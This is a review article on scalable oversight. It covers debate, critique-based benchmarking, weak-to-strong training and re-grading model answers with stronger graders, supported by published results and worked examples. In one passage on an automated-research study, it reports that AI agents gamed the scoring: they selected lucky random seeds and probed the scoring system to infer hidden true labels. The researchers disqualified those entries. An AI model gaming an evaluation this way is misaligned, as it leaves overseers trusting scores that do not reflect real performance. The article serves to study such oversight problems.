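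Marro and colleagues also compared surviving answers to the same question. If two answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong and its critic failed to show it. GPT-5.4 found a contradiction in 160 of 3,779 pairs (4.2%). The rate was 14–18% for pairs that included an answer from GPT-3.5 but at most 0.4% for pairs of frontier models. They take this as a sign that the method misses fewer errors as models improve. That is plausible, but frontier models' answers may also agree because they contain the same mistakes. Goel and colleagues found that more accurate models tended to make more similar errors, so this possibility deserves some weight.

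Mathematics also suits the method unusually well, because a wrong proof has a wrong step that someone can point to. Marro and colleagues caution against using it where errors can't be pointed to in this way, as in much creative writing or policy analysis. A treatment plan may contain no false statements and still be bad because there is a better plan that nobody suggested.

### Debate before a weak judge

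Critique-Resilient Benchmarking has the same basic structure as debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018 for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. In debate, two strong models argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge picks the winner. Proponents hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer, right or wrong.

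In early studies, how much debate helped depended on what the judge could see. As Elasky and colleagues recount, Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debate helped judges answer questions about a passage they couldn't read, because the debaters presented evidence from it. The advantage shrank when the judge could read the passage too. Kenton and colleagues, also in 2024, had weak models judge strong ones on mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images, and found smaller gains over consultancy. Grading usually resembles the cases with smaller gains, since the judge can see the whole answer and the difficulty is in understanding it.

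*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kenton's and Khan's groups also found that a judge of fixed ability became more accurate when the debaters were more capable. That is good news for supervision, but it means a judge's accuracy in a debate depends partly on the debaters' ability.

People with strong opinions can benefit from debate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people to judge whether factual claims about COVID-19 were true. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical of them. Each person judged a claim, discussed it for three rounds with either two opposed debaters or one consultant, and judged it again. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, with access to reference sources. The table shows the share of correct judgments before and after the discussion.

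| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate's advantage over consultancy was about 10 points overall, but among sceptics it was 4.7 points and not statistically significant. Much of the benefit came from protecting judges from bad advice. When a consultant argued for the wrong answer to judges who had started with the right one, only 49% kept it. An opposing debater makes this kind of persuasion harder. Judges were still wrong about 30% of the time after a debate, which is a high error rate for a grader.

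In the same study, model judges were about as accurate as people (69.8%), and more accurate when they played a person with a given background and beliefs (78.5%). Other results for model judges are less consistent. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) also compared judgments before and after a debate. Human accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, but model judges made no comparable gains in most settings. In one setting, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall narrowly missed statistical significance.

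### When a critic helps the judge

Elasky and colleagues offer an explanation for such mixed results. In their experiments, one copy of a strong model proposed an answer, and another copy, acting as critic, agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. The consultancy version had no critic, and the proposer defended its answer. No model had to argue for a position it had not chosen, so the comparison was fairer than one with consultants forced to defend wrong answers.

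They scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies correct answers and how well it identifies incorrect ones. Like balanced agreement, it gives a low score to a judge that approves everything, even if most answers are right.

| Task | Debater (share solved) | Judge (share solved) | Gain from debate | Judge checked for itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 | 98% |
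| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 | 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 | 53% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 | 91% |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 | 100% |

Gains over consultancy are in macro-F1 points. With a simpler prompt, the first gain fell to 7.3 points. The two small differences were not statistically significant. The last column shows how often the judge did some checking of its own in debates it judged correctly.

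Debate helped in the three pairings where the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. It failed in the two where neither condition held. The gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one, because it began to summarize the critic's opinion instead of testing it. Being a weak solver mattered less, since Gemini 3 Flash solved only an eighth of the puzzles and still gained 14 points.

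The judge improved mostly by rejecting more wrong answers. In the successful pairings, the share of wrong answers it endorsed fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of correct answers it rejected hardly changed. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so an evaluator could get most of the benefit from a single independent critique.

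Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge. The two conditions also held or failed together, so we can't tell how much each contributes. But in every successful pairing, the judge with a critic scored within three points of the critic alone. In effect, the judge was relying on the critic's ability to grade.

Weak judges may do better if the models they judge cooperate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement step by step instead of each trying to win. Compared with debate, this raised the weakest judge's performance by 6.3% on average, but lowered that of two stronger judges by 3.7% and 2.8%. These figures come from one pair of models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. The suggested reason is that a weak judge can check an agreed conclusion more easily than it can choose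 between two sophisticated arguments. However, two models with the same blind spot could agree on a wrong answer.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A judge can reject a flawed solution without having found the flaw. Recchia and colleagues point out that most research on debate and similar methods measures only whether the final verdict was right. A judge that distrusts every long proof will be right about the flawed ones, but it will also reject long proofs that are correct.

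*FindTheFlaws* is a group of datasets for testing this. It contains correct and flawed solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and the constructed language Lojban, with experts' notes on where most of the errors are. A model has to classify each solution as correct or flawed and identify the error if there is one. In one part, every argument reaches the right verdict on a computer program but gives the wrong reason.

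In Critique-Resilient Benchmarking, if the setter alleges one error and the adjudicator sees that the real error is somewhere else, the claim fails and the answerer wins. This rule stops critics from winning with vague suspicions, but it also means the answerer can get credit for an answer that the adjudicator knows is wrong.

### Finding errors without a judge

Some tasks don't need an adjudicator because a computer can determine the right answer. In *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval*, Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown (2025) had models write short programs and predict the output of one another's programs. Running a program gives the right answer, so the model that wrote it doesn't have to be able to predict the output. That model also writes nine wrong options, and each attempt at the question shows three of them alongside the right answer.

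Four weaker models, including GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 3.5, played 50 rounds. Two stronger models, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, then answered the same questions. The questions clearly separated the two stronger models, and the ranking changed little when those models joined in and set questions too. This is good evidence that a weak model can help measure a strong one, though here the weak model chooses the questions and the computer grades the answers.

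The choice of questions can still favour some models. When Gould and colleagues kept only questions that the setter could answer itself, most setters did better than every rival on their own questions. Gould and colleagues also warn that all the setters might share a blind spot, so that no question tests a particular weakness. A weak setter's questions will stop being useful once every strong model can answer them all, as any model that can run code already could.

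An evaluator can sometimes detect errors without knowing the right answer. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on Saturday and a 60% chance of rain at some point during the weekend, at least one figure is wrong. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) applied this idea to chess and forecasting. It found that a chess engine gave opposing evaluations of equivalent positions, and that GPT-4 forecast that sports records would improve and then worsen.

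These checks work however capable the model is, because the grader only has to understand the rule that the answers break. They give a minimum count of the model's errors. Passing them shows much less, since a forecaster with wrong but coherent probabilities would always pass. Marro and colleagues counted contradictions between surviving answers, which are similar evidence but come from different models instead of one.

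### From the grader to the critics

Suppose the adjudicator in Critique-Resilient Benchmarking never makes a mistake. A correct answer then always wins, provided it is clear enough to check, while a wrong answer loses only if the critic finds an error in it. In the notation used earlier, p is 1, and q is the share of wrong answers in which the critic finds an error and proves it. For a model with a true score of b, the bias becomes:

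$$g - b = (1-q)(1-b)$$

The bias can't be negative, and it is zero only if the critic finds every error or there are no errors. A perfect adjudicator doesn't reduce it. The next table shows two models that each answer 100 questions, with the same perfect adjudicator but different critics.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| True score | 80% | 70% |
| Wrong answers exposed by critic 1 | 16 of 20 | 12 of 30 |
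| **Score with critic 1** | **84%** | **88%** |
| Wrong answers exposed by critic 2 | 18 of 20 | 27 of 30 |
| **Score with critic 2** | **82%** | **73%** |

Critic 1 ranks model Y, the worse model, higher because it misses most of Y's errors. This could happen if critic 1 resembles model Y and makes the same mistakes, or if model Y writes in a way that makes its errors hard to locate. Marro and colleagues warn of a version of the second possibility, that models might learn to make errors that escape detection.

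Adding critics helps to the extent that they miss different errors. Three critics that each find half of the errors will together find 87.5% of them if they find errors independently, but only 50% if they all find the same ones. Marro and colleagues also note that an evaluator can run new and stronger critics on the existing questions. A critic's claims are easier to audit than a grader's overall verdict because each claim names a particular step that others can check. It is much harder to audit cases where a critic claims no error, and the absence of a claim decided 63% of the outcomes in the experiment.

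An evaluator can estimate what fraction of errors the critics miss by giving them solutions with known errors, such as those in *FindTheFlaws*. A critic that finds 60% of these has a q of about 0.6 for errors of that kind. But experts wrote these errors or could identify them, and a stronger model's errors may be harder to find.

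## Training a strong model on a weak grader's labels

A developer can also use a weak grader's labels to train a strong model. The grader's mistakes may then change the model's behavior as well as its score. The model usually ends up better than the grader, even though this training rewards it for reproducing the grader's labels. This suggests that the labels draw out abilities the grader doesn't have.

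### The original experiment

The best-known test of this dates from 2023, when a team at OpenAI used small models as stand-ins for people supervising a model more capable than themselves. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, describe the procedure for each task:

1. Train a small model, the supervisor, on true labels, then have it label new examples.
2. Train a larger model, the student, on the supervisor's labels.
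3. Train another copy of the larger model on true labels. Its score is the ceiling, an estimate of the best the student could do.
4. Test all three models against true labels.

They measured success by the **performance gap recovered**:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong score} - \text{weak score}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak score}}$$

If the supervisor scores 60, the student 72 and the ceiling model 80, the student has recovered 12 points of the 20-point gap, so the PGR is 0.6. A PGR of 0 means the student does no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as it would have if trained on true labels.

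The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computation as pretraining the smallest. Students outperformed their supervisors in almost every pairing, but the margin varied widely.

| Task | What the model predicts | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | One of two labels, for example on sentiment or ethics | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often over 50% for the largest students |
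| Chess puzzles | The best next move | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, and up to 40% or more when the two models were close in size |
| ChatGPT reward modelling | Which of two replies people preferred | Usually about 10%, and almost never over 20% |

The poor result on the last task matters because developers use reward models to train chatbots on human preferences. Burns and colleagues concluded that such training may work badly for models much more capable than people.

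The results depended heavily on the training method. On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues tried rewarding the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%, though it slightly hurt smaller students. Training a chain of models, each supervising a larger one, improved results in chess, but neither method worked on every task.

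### Copying the supervisor's mistakes

Suppose a supervisor is right on 60 of 100 yes-or-no questions. The table compares two students.

| | Right where the supervisor is right | Right where the supervisor is wrong | True score | Score against the supervisor's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent student | 50 of 60 | 22 of 40 | **72** | **68** |
| Perfect imitator | 60 of 60 | 0 of 40 | **60** | **100** |

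The independent student agrees with the supervisor on 50 questions that both get right and 18 that both get wrong. It is 12 points more accurate than the imitator but scores 32 points lower against the supervisor's labels. The same rank reversal occurs when a grader's answers are used as the answer key. The reversal does more harm in training, because each step moves the student towards the supervisor's labels. If the student matches them perfectly, it recovers none of the performance gap.

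Burns and colleagues found that students copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. The students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have shared some errors. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its true accuracy often rose early in training and then fell, all within the first pass through the data. Stopping each run at its best point, which the researchers identified using true labels, would have raised the share of the gap recovered by about 15 percentage points on the language tasks and 5 on reward modelling.

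Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, even though they should fit arbitrary labels more easily. Burns and colleagues warn that these results may be too optimistic, because their students had no special practice in predicting small models' mistakes. Future models will have learned from huge amounts of human writing and may predict human mistakes very well.

Collecting more labels doesn't solve the problem. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves that, in its mathematical framework, a student trained on weak labels may not approach the right answers even with unlimited data. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) argues that an intermediate number of labels works best. It cites a large study by Busbridge and colleagues in which adding teacher-labelled examples eventually eliminated the student's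 advantage.

How much harm a mistake does depends on whether the student can learn it. Imagine a student that can only fit straight lines. If the supervisor's labels wobble around the true line, the student smooths out the wobbles. If they follow a line with the wrong slope, the student learns the wrong slope. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, make this precise for students that keep the part of the labels they can represent and discard the rest. The average squared errors are then:

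$$\text{supervisor's error} = E_{\text{in}} + E_{\text{out}}, \qquad \text{student's error} = A + E_{\text{in}}$$

E_in is the part of the supervisor's error that the student can represent, E_out is the part it can't, and A is the error the student would make even with perfect labels. The student therefore beats its supervisor exactly when E_out is larger than A. Equally accurate supervisors can differ greatly in how much their labels help. In one of Li and Cai's examples, two groups of supervisors have the same average error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one group and 6 with the other. The proof covers only simple learners, and fine-tuning a whole language model is more complicated.

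### Supervisors that differ from the student

Goel and colleagues found similar evidence in language models. They paired four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion, and trained each pair on 15 of the language tasks from the original experiment. Before training, they used the measure that corrects for accuracy to see how similar the two models' mistakes were. Students gained more on tasks where their mistakes differed more from the supervisor's. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, but −0.35 after controlling for the difference in the two models' accuracy. Most of the raw correlation may therefore reflect how much better the supervisor was to begin with, and the remaining correlation doesn't prove causation.

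The average accuracies show how much room for improvement remained:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student trained on the supervisor's labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on true labels | 86.3% |
| Estimated ceiling if the student also learned everything the supervisor knew | 89.2% |

The "weak" supervisor was more accurate than the untrained student because it had already trained on the task. On these averages, the student recovered 46% of the gap to the usual ceiling, but only 33% of the gap to the higher ceiling.

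To find out where the gains came from, Goel and colleagues looked at the test questions on which the supervisor and the true-label model disagreed. The weakly trained student was right on 71.9% of the questions that only the true-label model got right, which it couldn't have achieved by copying the supervisor. It was also right on 42.2% of the questions that only the supervisor got right. Goel and colleagues attribute this to knowledge passed from the supervisor to the student. Some of the 42.2% is probably due to chance, because two training runs of the same model rarely miss exactly the same questions, and a guess between two labels is often right.

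*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) trained chat models on preferences and found larger improvements when the weak and strong models were closer in size, with the best results when they were the same size. Models of the same size can still make different mistakes, but this finding is a reason not to assume that a more distant supervisor is always better.

### Stronger supervisors and misleading percentages

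A more capable supervisor usually helps. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, had small models write out their reasoning on mathematics problems and trained larger models, the students, to imitate it, including the reasoning that led to wrong answers. Their ceiling was the performance of the same students after reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. The table gives model sizes in billions of parameters and scores on MATH500, a set of 500 problems.

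| Student | Supervisor | Supervisor's score | Student before | Student after | Ceiling | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.5B | 32.2 | 60.2 | 52.0 | 80.2 | 41% |
| 7B | 1.5B | 59.0 | 60.2 | 71.2 | 80.2 | 58% |
| 14B | 1.5B | 59.0 | 62.2 | 70.2 | 80.6 | 52% |
| 14B | 7B | 77.8 | 62.2 | 80.0 | 80.6 | 79% |

For both students, the better supervisor led to a higher score and a larger recovered gap. But the percentage can be misleading. In the first row, training lowered the student's score by 8.2 points, yet the student "recovered" 41% of the gap, because the formula measures improvement from the supervisor's score of 32.2 rather than from the student's own score before training.

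The last row has a different problem, which is that the supervisor is only 2.8 points (14 of 500 problems) below the ceiling. When Yuan and colleagues kept only the reasoning that reached correct answers, the student solved four more problems and the recovered gap rose from 79% to 107%. Chance alone could easily change a score by four problems out of 500.

Other researchers measure improvement from the student's own score before training, as *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) does in a study of multiple-choice questions. Its 13-billion-parameter student scored 73.8% without training, 74.7% after training on randomly chosen weak labels and 81.2% after training on true labels, so by this measure it recovered 12% of the possible improvement. The supervisor scored 43.1%, so the original formula would give 83%. By the newer measure, the student in the first row of the table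 would have recovered −41% instead of 41%. Percentages from different papers can't be compared without checking which starting score each paper uses, and the underlying scores are more informative than either percentage.

*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) found, in a theoretical model and simulations, that a more informative supervisor reduced the student's error only if the student's initial training had given it a useful representation of the problem.

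### Choosing the settings without true labels

Both versions of the recovered gap use true labels for every score. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that nobody would have such labels for the tasks the method is meant for, which people can't evaluate. They also compared their methods against true labels during development, but kept GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks out of that process.

Without true labels, a developer still has to decide which method to use and when to stop training. The supervisor's labels are a poor basis for these choices, because a model can match them better by copying the supervisor's errors. On the language tasks, stopping when agreement with the supervisor was highest recovered about 10 percentage points less of the gap than stopping when true accuracy was highest.

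*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, gives the clearest evidence of how much these choices matter. The supervisor had half a billion parameters, the student had 4 billion, and the task was to predict which chat replies people prefer. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. Nine AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for a total of 800 hours and reached 0.97 with the same two models.

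The agents could not see the true labels directly, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and receive a PGR each time. Wen and colleagues say this effectively turned the test set into a validation set, which is data used to choose between methods. Some agents trained with many random seeds and kept the one that happened to score best. Others worked out individual labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. The researchers detected such tricks and disqualified the entries, but the search as a whole still depended on true labels.

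Tests on new tasks better show what the agents found. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. The second-best reached 0.75 in mathematics but worsened performance in coding. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. Settings chosen with true labels on one task may therefore not suit a task without them.

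Several methods try to manage with fewer true labels or none:

- **Watching the student's predictions.** Yuan, Feng and Liu (2025), in *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data*, track how much a model's predictions on its training examples change during training. They stop when the changes are smallest, which they found usually happens before the model fits too many wrong labels. They designed this for noisy labels in general, so it may work less well when the mistakes follow a pattern that the student can learn.
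- **Comparing internal representations.** *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses the two models' internal representations to predict how well the training will work. The predictions correlated with the results under most settings. In one experiment, however, the researchers tuned the settings for each dataset and reported the best correlation, which requires knowing the results.
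- **Filtering the labels.** Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained a small network to recognize from a supervisor's internal activity whether its answer was right. The network learned from questions with known answers, then selected labels on other multiple-choice benchmarks. Students trained on the selected labels were statistically level with true-label training in five of eight cases, better in one and worse in two. The network was less reliable when the format of the task changed, for instance from multiple-choice questions to chess.

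The usual tests may also overstate how well such methods work. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) examined methods that train models without any labels or only on easy examples. They built three kinds of datasets, where some feature was more prominent than the truth, where one answer was much more common than the other, or where some questions had no clear answer. No method did reliably well on any of the three kinds, and combining methods helped only partly.

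Even an ideal method cannot always tell, from any amount of unlabelled data, whether training on a supervisor's labels will reduce a student's error. Li and Cai construct two situations in which everything a developer can observe without true labels is identical, including the supervisors' labels and the trained students. Training on the first supervisor's labels reduces the squared error by 3 in one situation and increases it by 1 in the other. A few true labels can show which situation the developer is in. For choosing between supervisors, the number needed depends on how many real differences between them remain unresolved, not on the size of the student.

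### What the student can do at least

If a student is trained on labels from a supervisor that scores 60, and then scores 72 against true labels, 72 is a lower bound on the student's capability, apart from sampling error. The supervisor's mistakes can't have inflated this score, because the supervisor didn't grade the test. If the developer chose the best of many runs on the same test, the bound needs checking on fresh questions.

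The bound applies to the student after training. To conclude that the student had the capability before training, an evaluator has to rule out other sources. Copying some labels and guessing the rest would give a score between 50 and 60, so it can't explain a score of 72. But the student may have learned from the labels by averaging out the supervisor's random errors or, as Goel and colleagues suggest, combined the supervisor's knowledge with its own.

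The supervisor's labels alone can't provide such a bound, because a score based on them can differ from the true score by as much as the supervisor's error rate. In the example that rate is 40%, so the independent student's score of 68 guarantees only that its true score is at least 28. Even perfect agreement guarantees only a true score of at least 60, which is the supervisor's own score, so no level of agreement can prove that a student outperforms this supervisor.

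A low score after weak training is much less informative than a high one, because it can badly underestimate what the model can do. The 7-billion-parameter student that scored 52.0 under the weakest supervisor had scored 60.2 before training and reached 80.2 with reinforcement learning. The student that recovered 23% of the gap with the researchers' methods recovered nearly all of it with the agents' best method.

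A model can also have an ability and not apply it to the task. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a deliberately impossible test in which the poem that mentioned the sun always counted as better. The researchers told a 70-billion-parameter Llama model only to judge which poem was better, without giving it any labels, and it did no better than chance. A model of that size can surely find the word "sun" in a poem, but nothing in its instructions indicated that this was the criterion.

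Failure to elicit a capability is better evidence that the model lacks it when evaluators have tried more supervisors and methods, especially if training on true labels fails too. It is still not proof, because training on filtered weak labels sometimes worked better than training on true ones. A weak supervisor's failure to elicit a dangerous capability is therefore not enough to show that a model lacks it.

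## Re-grading the same answers with stronger graders

An evaluator can store a model's answers and grade them again when a better grader becomes available. If the score was 82% and stays there when a much more accurate grader marks the same answers, the old grader's weakness probably had little effect on it. If the score falls to 65%, the original score depended heavily on the grader.

The re-grading test applies this idea to a series of graders. The evaluator measures how strong each grader is at the task and has every grader mark all the stored answers. The evaluator then reports the models' scores, the gaps between those scores and the models' ranking for each grader, from weakest to strongest. Each of the studies below does only part of this.

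### What should happen as the grader improves

The table gives invented results for three models. The evaluator has measured each grader's strength, which is its true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate, on other answers with known verdicts. The last column, which the evaluator can't see, shows what a perfect grader would report.

| | Grader 1 | Grader 2 | Grader 3 | Perfect grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
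| Grader's strength | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 1 |
| Model A | 67% | 79% | 86.5% | **90%** |
| Model B | 64% | 73% | 78% | **80%** |
| Model C | 49% | 61% | 82% | **90%** |
| A's lead over B | 3 | 6 | 8.5 | **10** |
| C's lead over B | −15 | −12 | 4 | **10** |

All the scores are still rising at grader 3, so none of them is a safe estimate of a model's level. A's lead over B is also rising, but in a regular way. If each grader's error rates are the same for both models, the earlier formula for constant error rates lets the evaluator recover the gap between their true scores t from the gap between their grader scores s:

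$$t_A - t_B = \frac{s_A - s_B}{p + q - 1}$$

Here p is the true-positive rate and 1 − q is the false-positive rate. The three graders give 3/0.30, 6/0.60 and 8.5/0.85, which all equal 10. This agreement is good evidence that the error rates are the same for A and B, and the evaluator gets the right answer without a perfect grader.

Model C uses methods that the graders find hard to follow. The first two graders put it far below B, and the third puts it above. Dividing the gap between C and B by each grader's strength gives −50, −20 and about 5, so the graders' error rates for C must differ from their rates for B. The evaluator can conclude that the order of B and C depends on the grader, but shouldn't extrapolate. The third grader still underrates C, since it puts A 4.5 points ahead even though A and C are equally good.

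### Swapping graders of similar strength

A more common check is to replace the grader with another of about the same quality. *TutorCaseBench* (2026) tests how well models tutor students who refuse to work, withdraw or become upset. Gemini 3.1 Pro marks each reply against a rubric drawn from published case studies, and a reply succeeds if it meets at least one criterion. Gemini models also helped build the benchmark, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of the 11 models tested, so the researchers repeated the marking with a different grader. They report consistent results.

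Swapping judges is a sensible way to check for favouritism, and the check was needed here because the top scores were so close. On replies to the student's latest message, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 67.5%, GPT-5.5 67.2% and Claude Opus 4.7 67.0%, so even a very slight preference could have decided the winner. But a swap reveals little about the effect of grader strength unless one judge is known to be better than the other. If two judges are equally good and neither can see why an unusual reply would help a particular child, they will agree about it.

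Evaluators often summarize such checks with a rank correlation, which is a poor guide to the order of models with similar scores, as the mathematics rankings from Critique-Resilient Benchmarking showed. Here, Spearman's correlation would still be 0.95 if Claude Opus 4.7 (55.8%) lost first place overall to GPT-5.5 (54.7%) and four other pairs of neighbouring models also swapped places.

In *The Progress Illusion*, Xu, Gaur and colleagues tested model graders on pairs of systems that were close in capability and found that every grader's correlation with human judgments was worryingly low. Researchers usually validate graders on a wide range of systems, but developers use them to choose between slightly different versions of a model.

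Both results can be true of the same grader. Kendall's τ, another rank correlation, is the share of pairs that a grader puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. Suppose ten models form five pairs of close rivals, and the grader always orders models from different pairs correctly but guesses within each pair. It gets 40 of the 45 comparisons right and, on average, half of the other 5. Its expected τ is (42.5 − 2.5)/45, or 0.89, across all ten models, but zero between close rivals. An evaluator who wants to know which of two leading models is better should therefore run the re-grading test on those two models.

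### Measuring the graders first

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) shows why ordering graders by size or release date can go wrong. Yang, Hou and Yang tested four sizes of Qwen3 as graders, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, along with several other models, on four datasets that already had human or expert labels. The table shows how often the graders gave the right verdict.

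| Dataset | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 32B | Best grader tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar (pairs of replies designed to mislead) | 46.3% | 67.8% | 90.0% |
| PandaLM (general pairs) | 77.9% | 76.9% | 85.7% |
| Chatbot Arena (public preferences) | 62.5% | 68.8% | 74.2% |
| Judge's Verdict (technical answers, three marks) | 59.5% | 53.0% | 68.0% |

On two of the datasets, the largest Qwen3 model did no better than the smallest. Yang and colleagues also compared each size with the next, and each version of another model, MiniMax, with its successor. After correcting for the 18 comparisons, they found statistically significant improvements only between the models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on LLMBar and Chatbot Arena. An evaluator who re-graded PandaLM answers with all four Qwen3 models would therefore be swapping graders of similar strength, even though the largest is almost twenty times the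 size of the smallest. On LLMBar the four models do differ in strength, but the weakest does no better than chance.

The study measured the accuracy of graders, but not how candidate models' scores change when the grader changes. It is therefore more useful for building the series of graders than as evidence about how rankings change. The best grader was different on three of the datasets, so an evaluator needs to measure grader strength again for each new task.

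Yang and colleagues tested whether one grader was stronger than another by looking only at the answers that exactly one of them graded correctly. Suppose the correct verdicts are known for 400 answers. The new grader is right on 50 that the old one got wrong, and wrong on 30 that the old one got right. Its accuracy is 5 percentage points higher, and if the graders were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would happen about 3% of the time. With a split of 45 to 35, the evaluator would have little reason to think the new grader is stronger.

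A grader's agreement with itself can't replace this measurement. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found two judges in commercial use that were more than 95% consistent but had a severe bias towards answers in a particular position. Yang and colleagues found that Qwen3 1.7B changed its verdict on 32% of LLMBar pairs when they reversed the order of the two replies, and that MiniMax-M2.7, a much better grader, changed its verdict on 14.7%.

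Taking several votes from one grader doesn't make it much stronger either. Using the majority of five votes from Qwen3 1.7B on each LLMBar pair raised its accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%. The votes mostly repeated the same mistakes, with a correlation between errors of at least 0.94 for every Qwen3 model. A series using one, three and five votes from the same model would therefore cover almost no range of grader strength.

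### Three graders and 500 stored answers

*RAG in a Trenchcoat* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the full test. It compared systems that give an AI assistant a memory of earlier conversations. LangMem and Mem0 store separate facts, while BRIDGE, the researchers' own system, stores notes on whole blocks of conversation. In one task, the assistant had to follow a rule in later work that the user had mentioned only once, such as limiting how often people can call any public web service, without a reminder. In another, the user had worked through a procedure four times without ever stating it, and the assistant had to list the steps for a new case.

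Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the answers first. Liu and colleagues then had GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini grade all 500 stored answers with the same prompt. The table shows the share of requirements that the systems met on these two tasks, according to each grader.

| Grader | LangMem, rules | BRIDGE, rules | Gap | BRIDGE, procedures | Best rival, procedures | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.0% | 35.0% | 45.0 | 87.9% | 54.5% (LangMem) | 33.3 |
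| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 45.0% | 40.0 | 96.0% | 79.8% (LangMem) | 16.2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 85.0% | 50.0% | 35.0 | 97.0% | 92.9% (Mem0) | 4.1 |

LangMem led on rules and BRIDGE led on procedures under every grader, so Liu and colleagues correctly conclude that their main comparisons keep their direction. But they could not have drawn the conclusion about procedures from GPT-4.1 mini's grades alone. Each task has just 20 scenarios, and they say that they don't interpret differences below about 15 points. BRIDGE's lead on procedures was only 4.1 points with GPT-4.1 mini as the grader, and 16.2 points, just above the threshold, with GPT-5. The runner-up on procedures also changed from LangMem to Mem0.

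The other two graders were more lenient than Gemini. GPT-5 turned 129 of Gemini's failures into passes and only 20 passes into failures, and for GPT-4.1 mini the figures were 195 and 16. Leniency alone can shrink a gap when scores are already high, so a better comparison uses the odds of passing, as Rasch models do. On procedures, BRIDGE's odds of meeting a requirement were about six times LangMem's under both Gemini's and GPT-5's grading. A more lenient grader would therefore produce the whole fall in the gap, from 33 points to 16, without being any worse at telling the systems apart. Under GPT-4.1 mini's grading, BRIDGE's odds were only 2.5 times those of its best rival, so leniency doesn't explain that result. These ratios are rough because there were so few scenarios.

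Liu and colleagues describe the other graders as weaker than Gemini, but they didn't measure the three graders' strength against a large set of human verdicts. The only human grading was a spot check they did themselves. If Gemini is the strongest grader, LangMem's lead on rules grows from 35 to 45 points as the grading improves, which is reassuring. But if Gemini is too strict and GPT-4.1 mini is more accurate, the lead shrinks as the grading improves.

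In one answer, the assistant using BRIDGE wrote a new public web service without a limit on calls, but suggested at the end that the user consider adding one. Gemini marked this as a failure because the rule made the limit compulsory. But the grading instructions also list an "unprompted mention" as one way to meet a requirement, so a more generous grader could reasonably pass the answer. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from the wording of the grading instructions, which the evaluator should fix before drawing conclusions about any model's strength.

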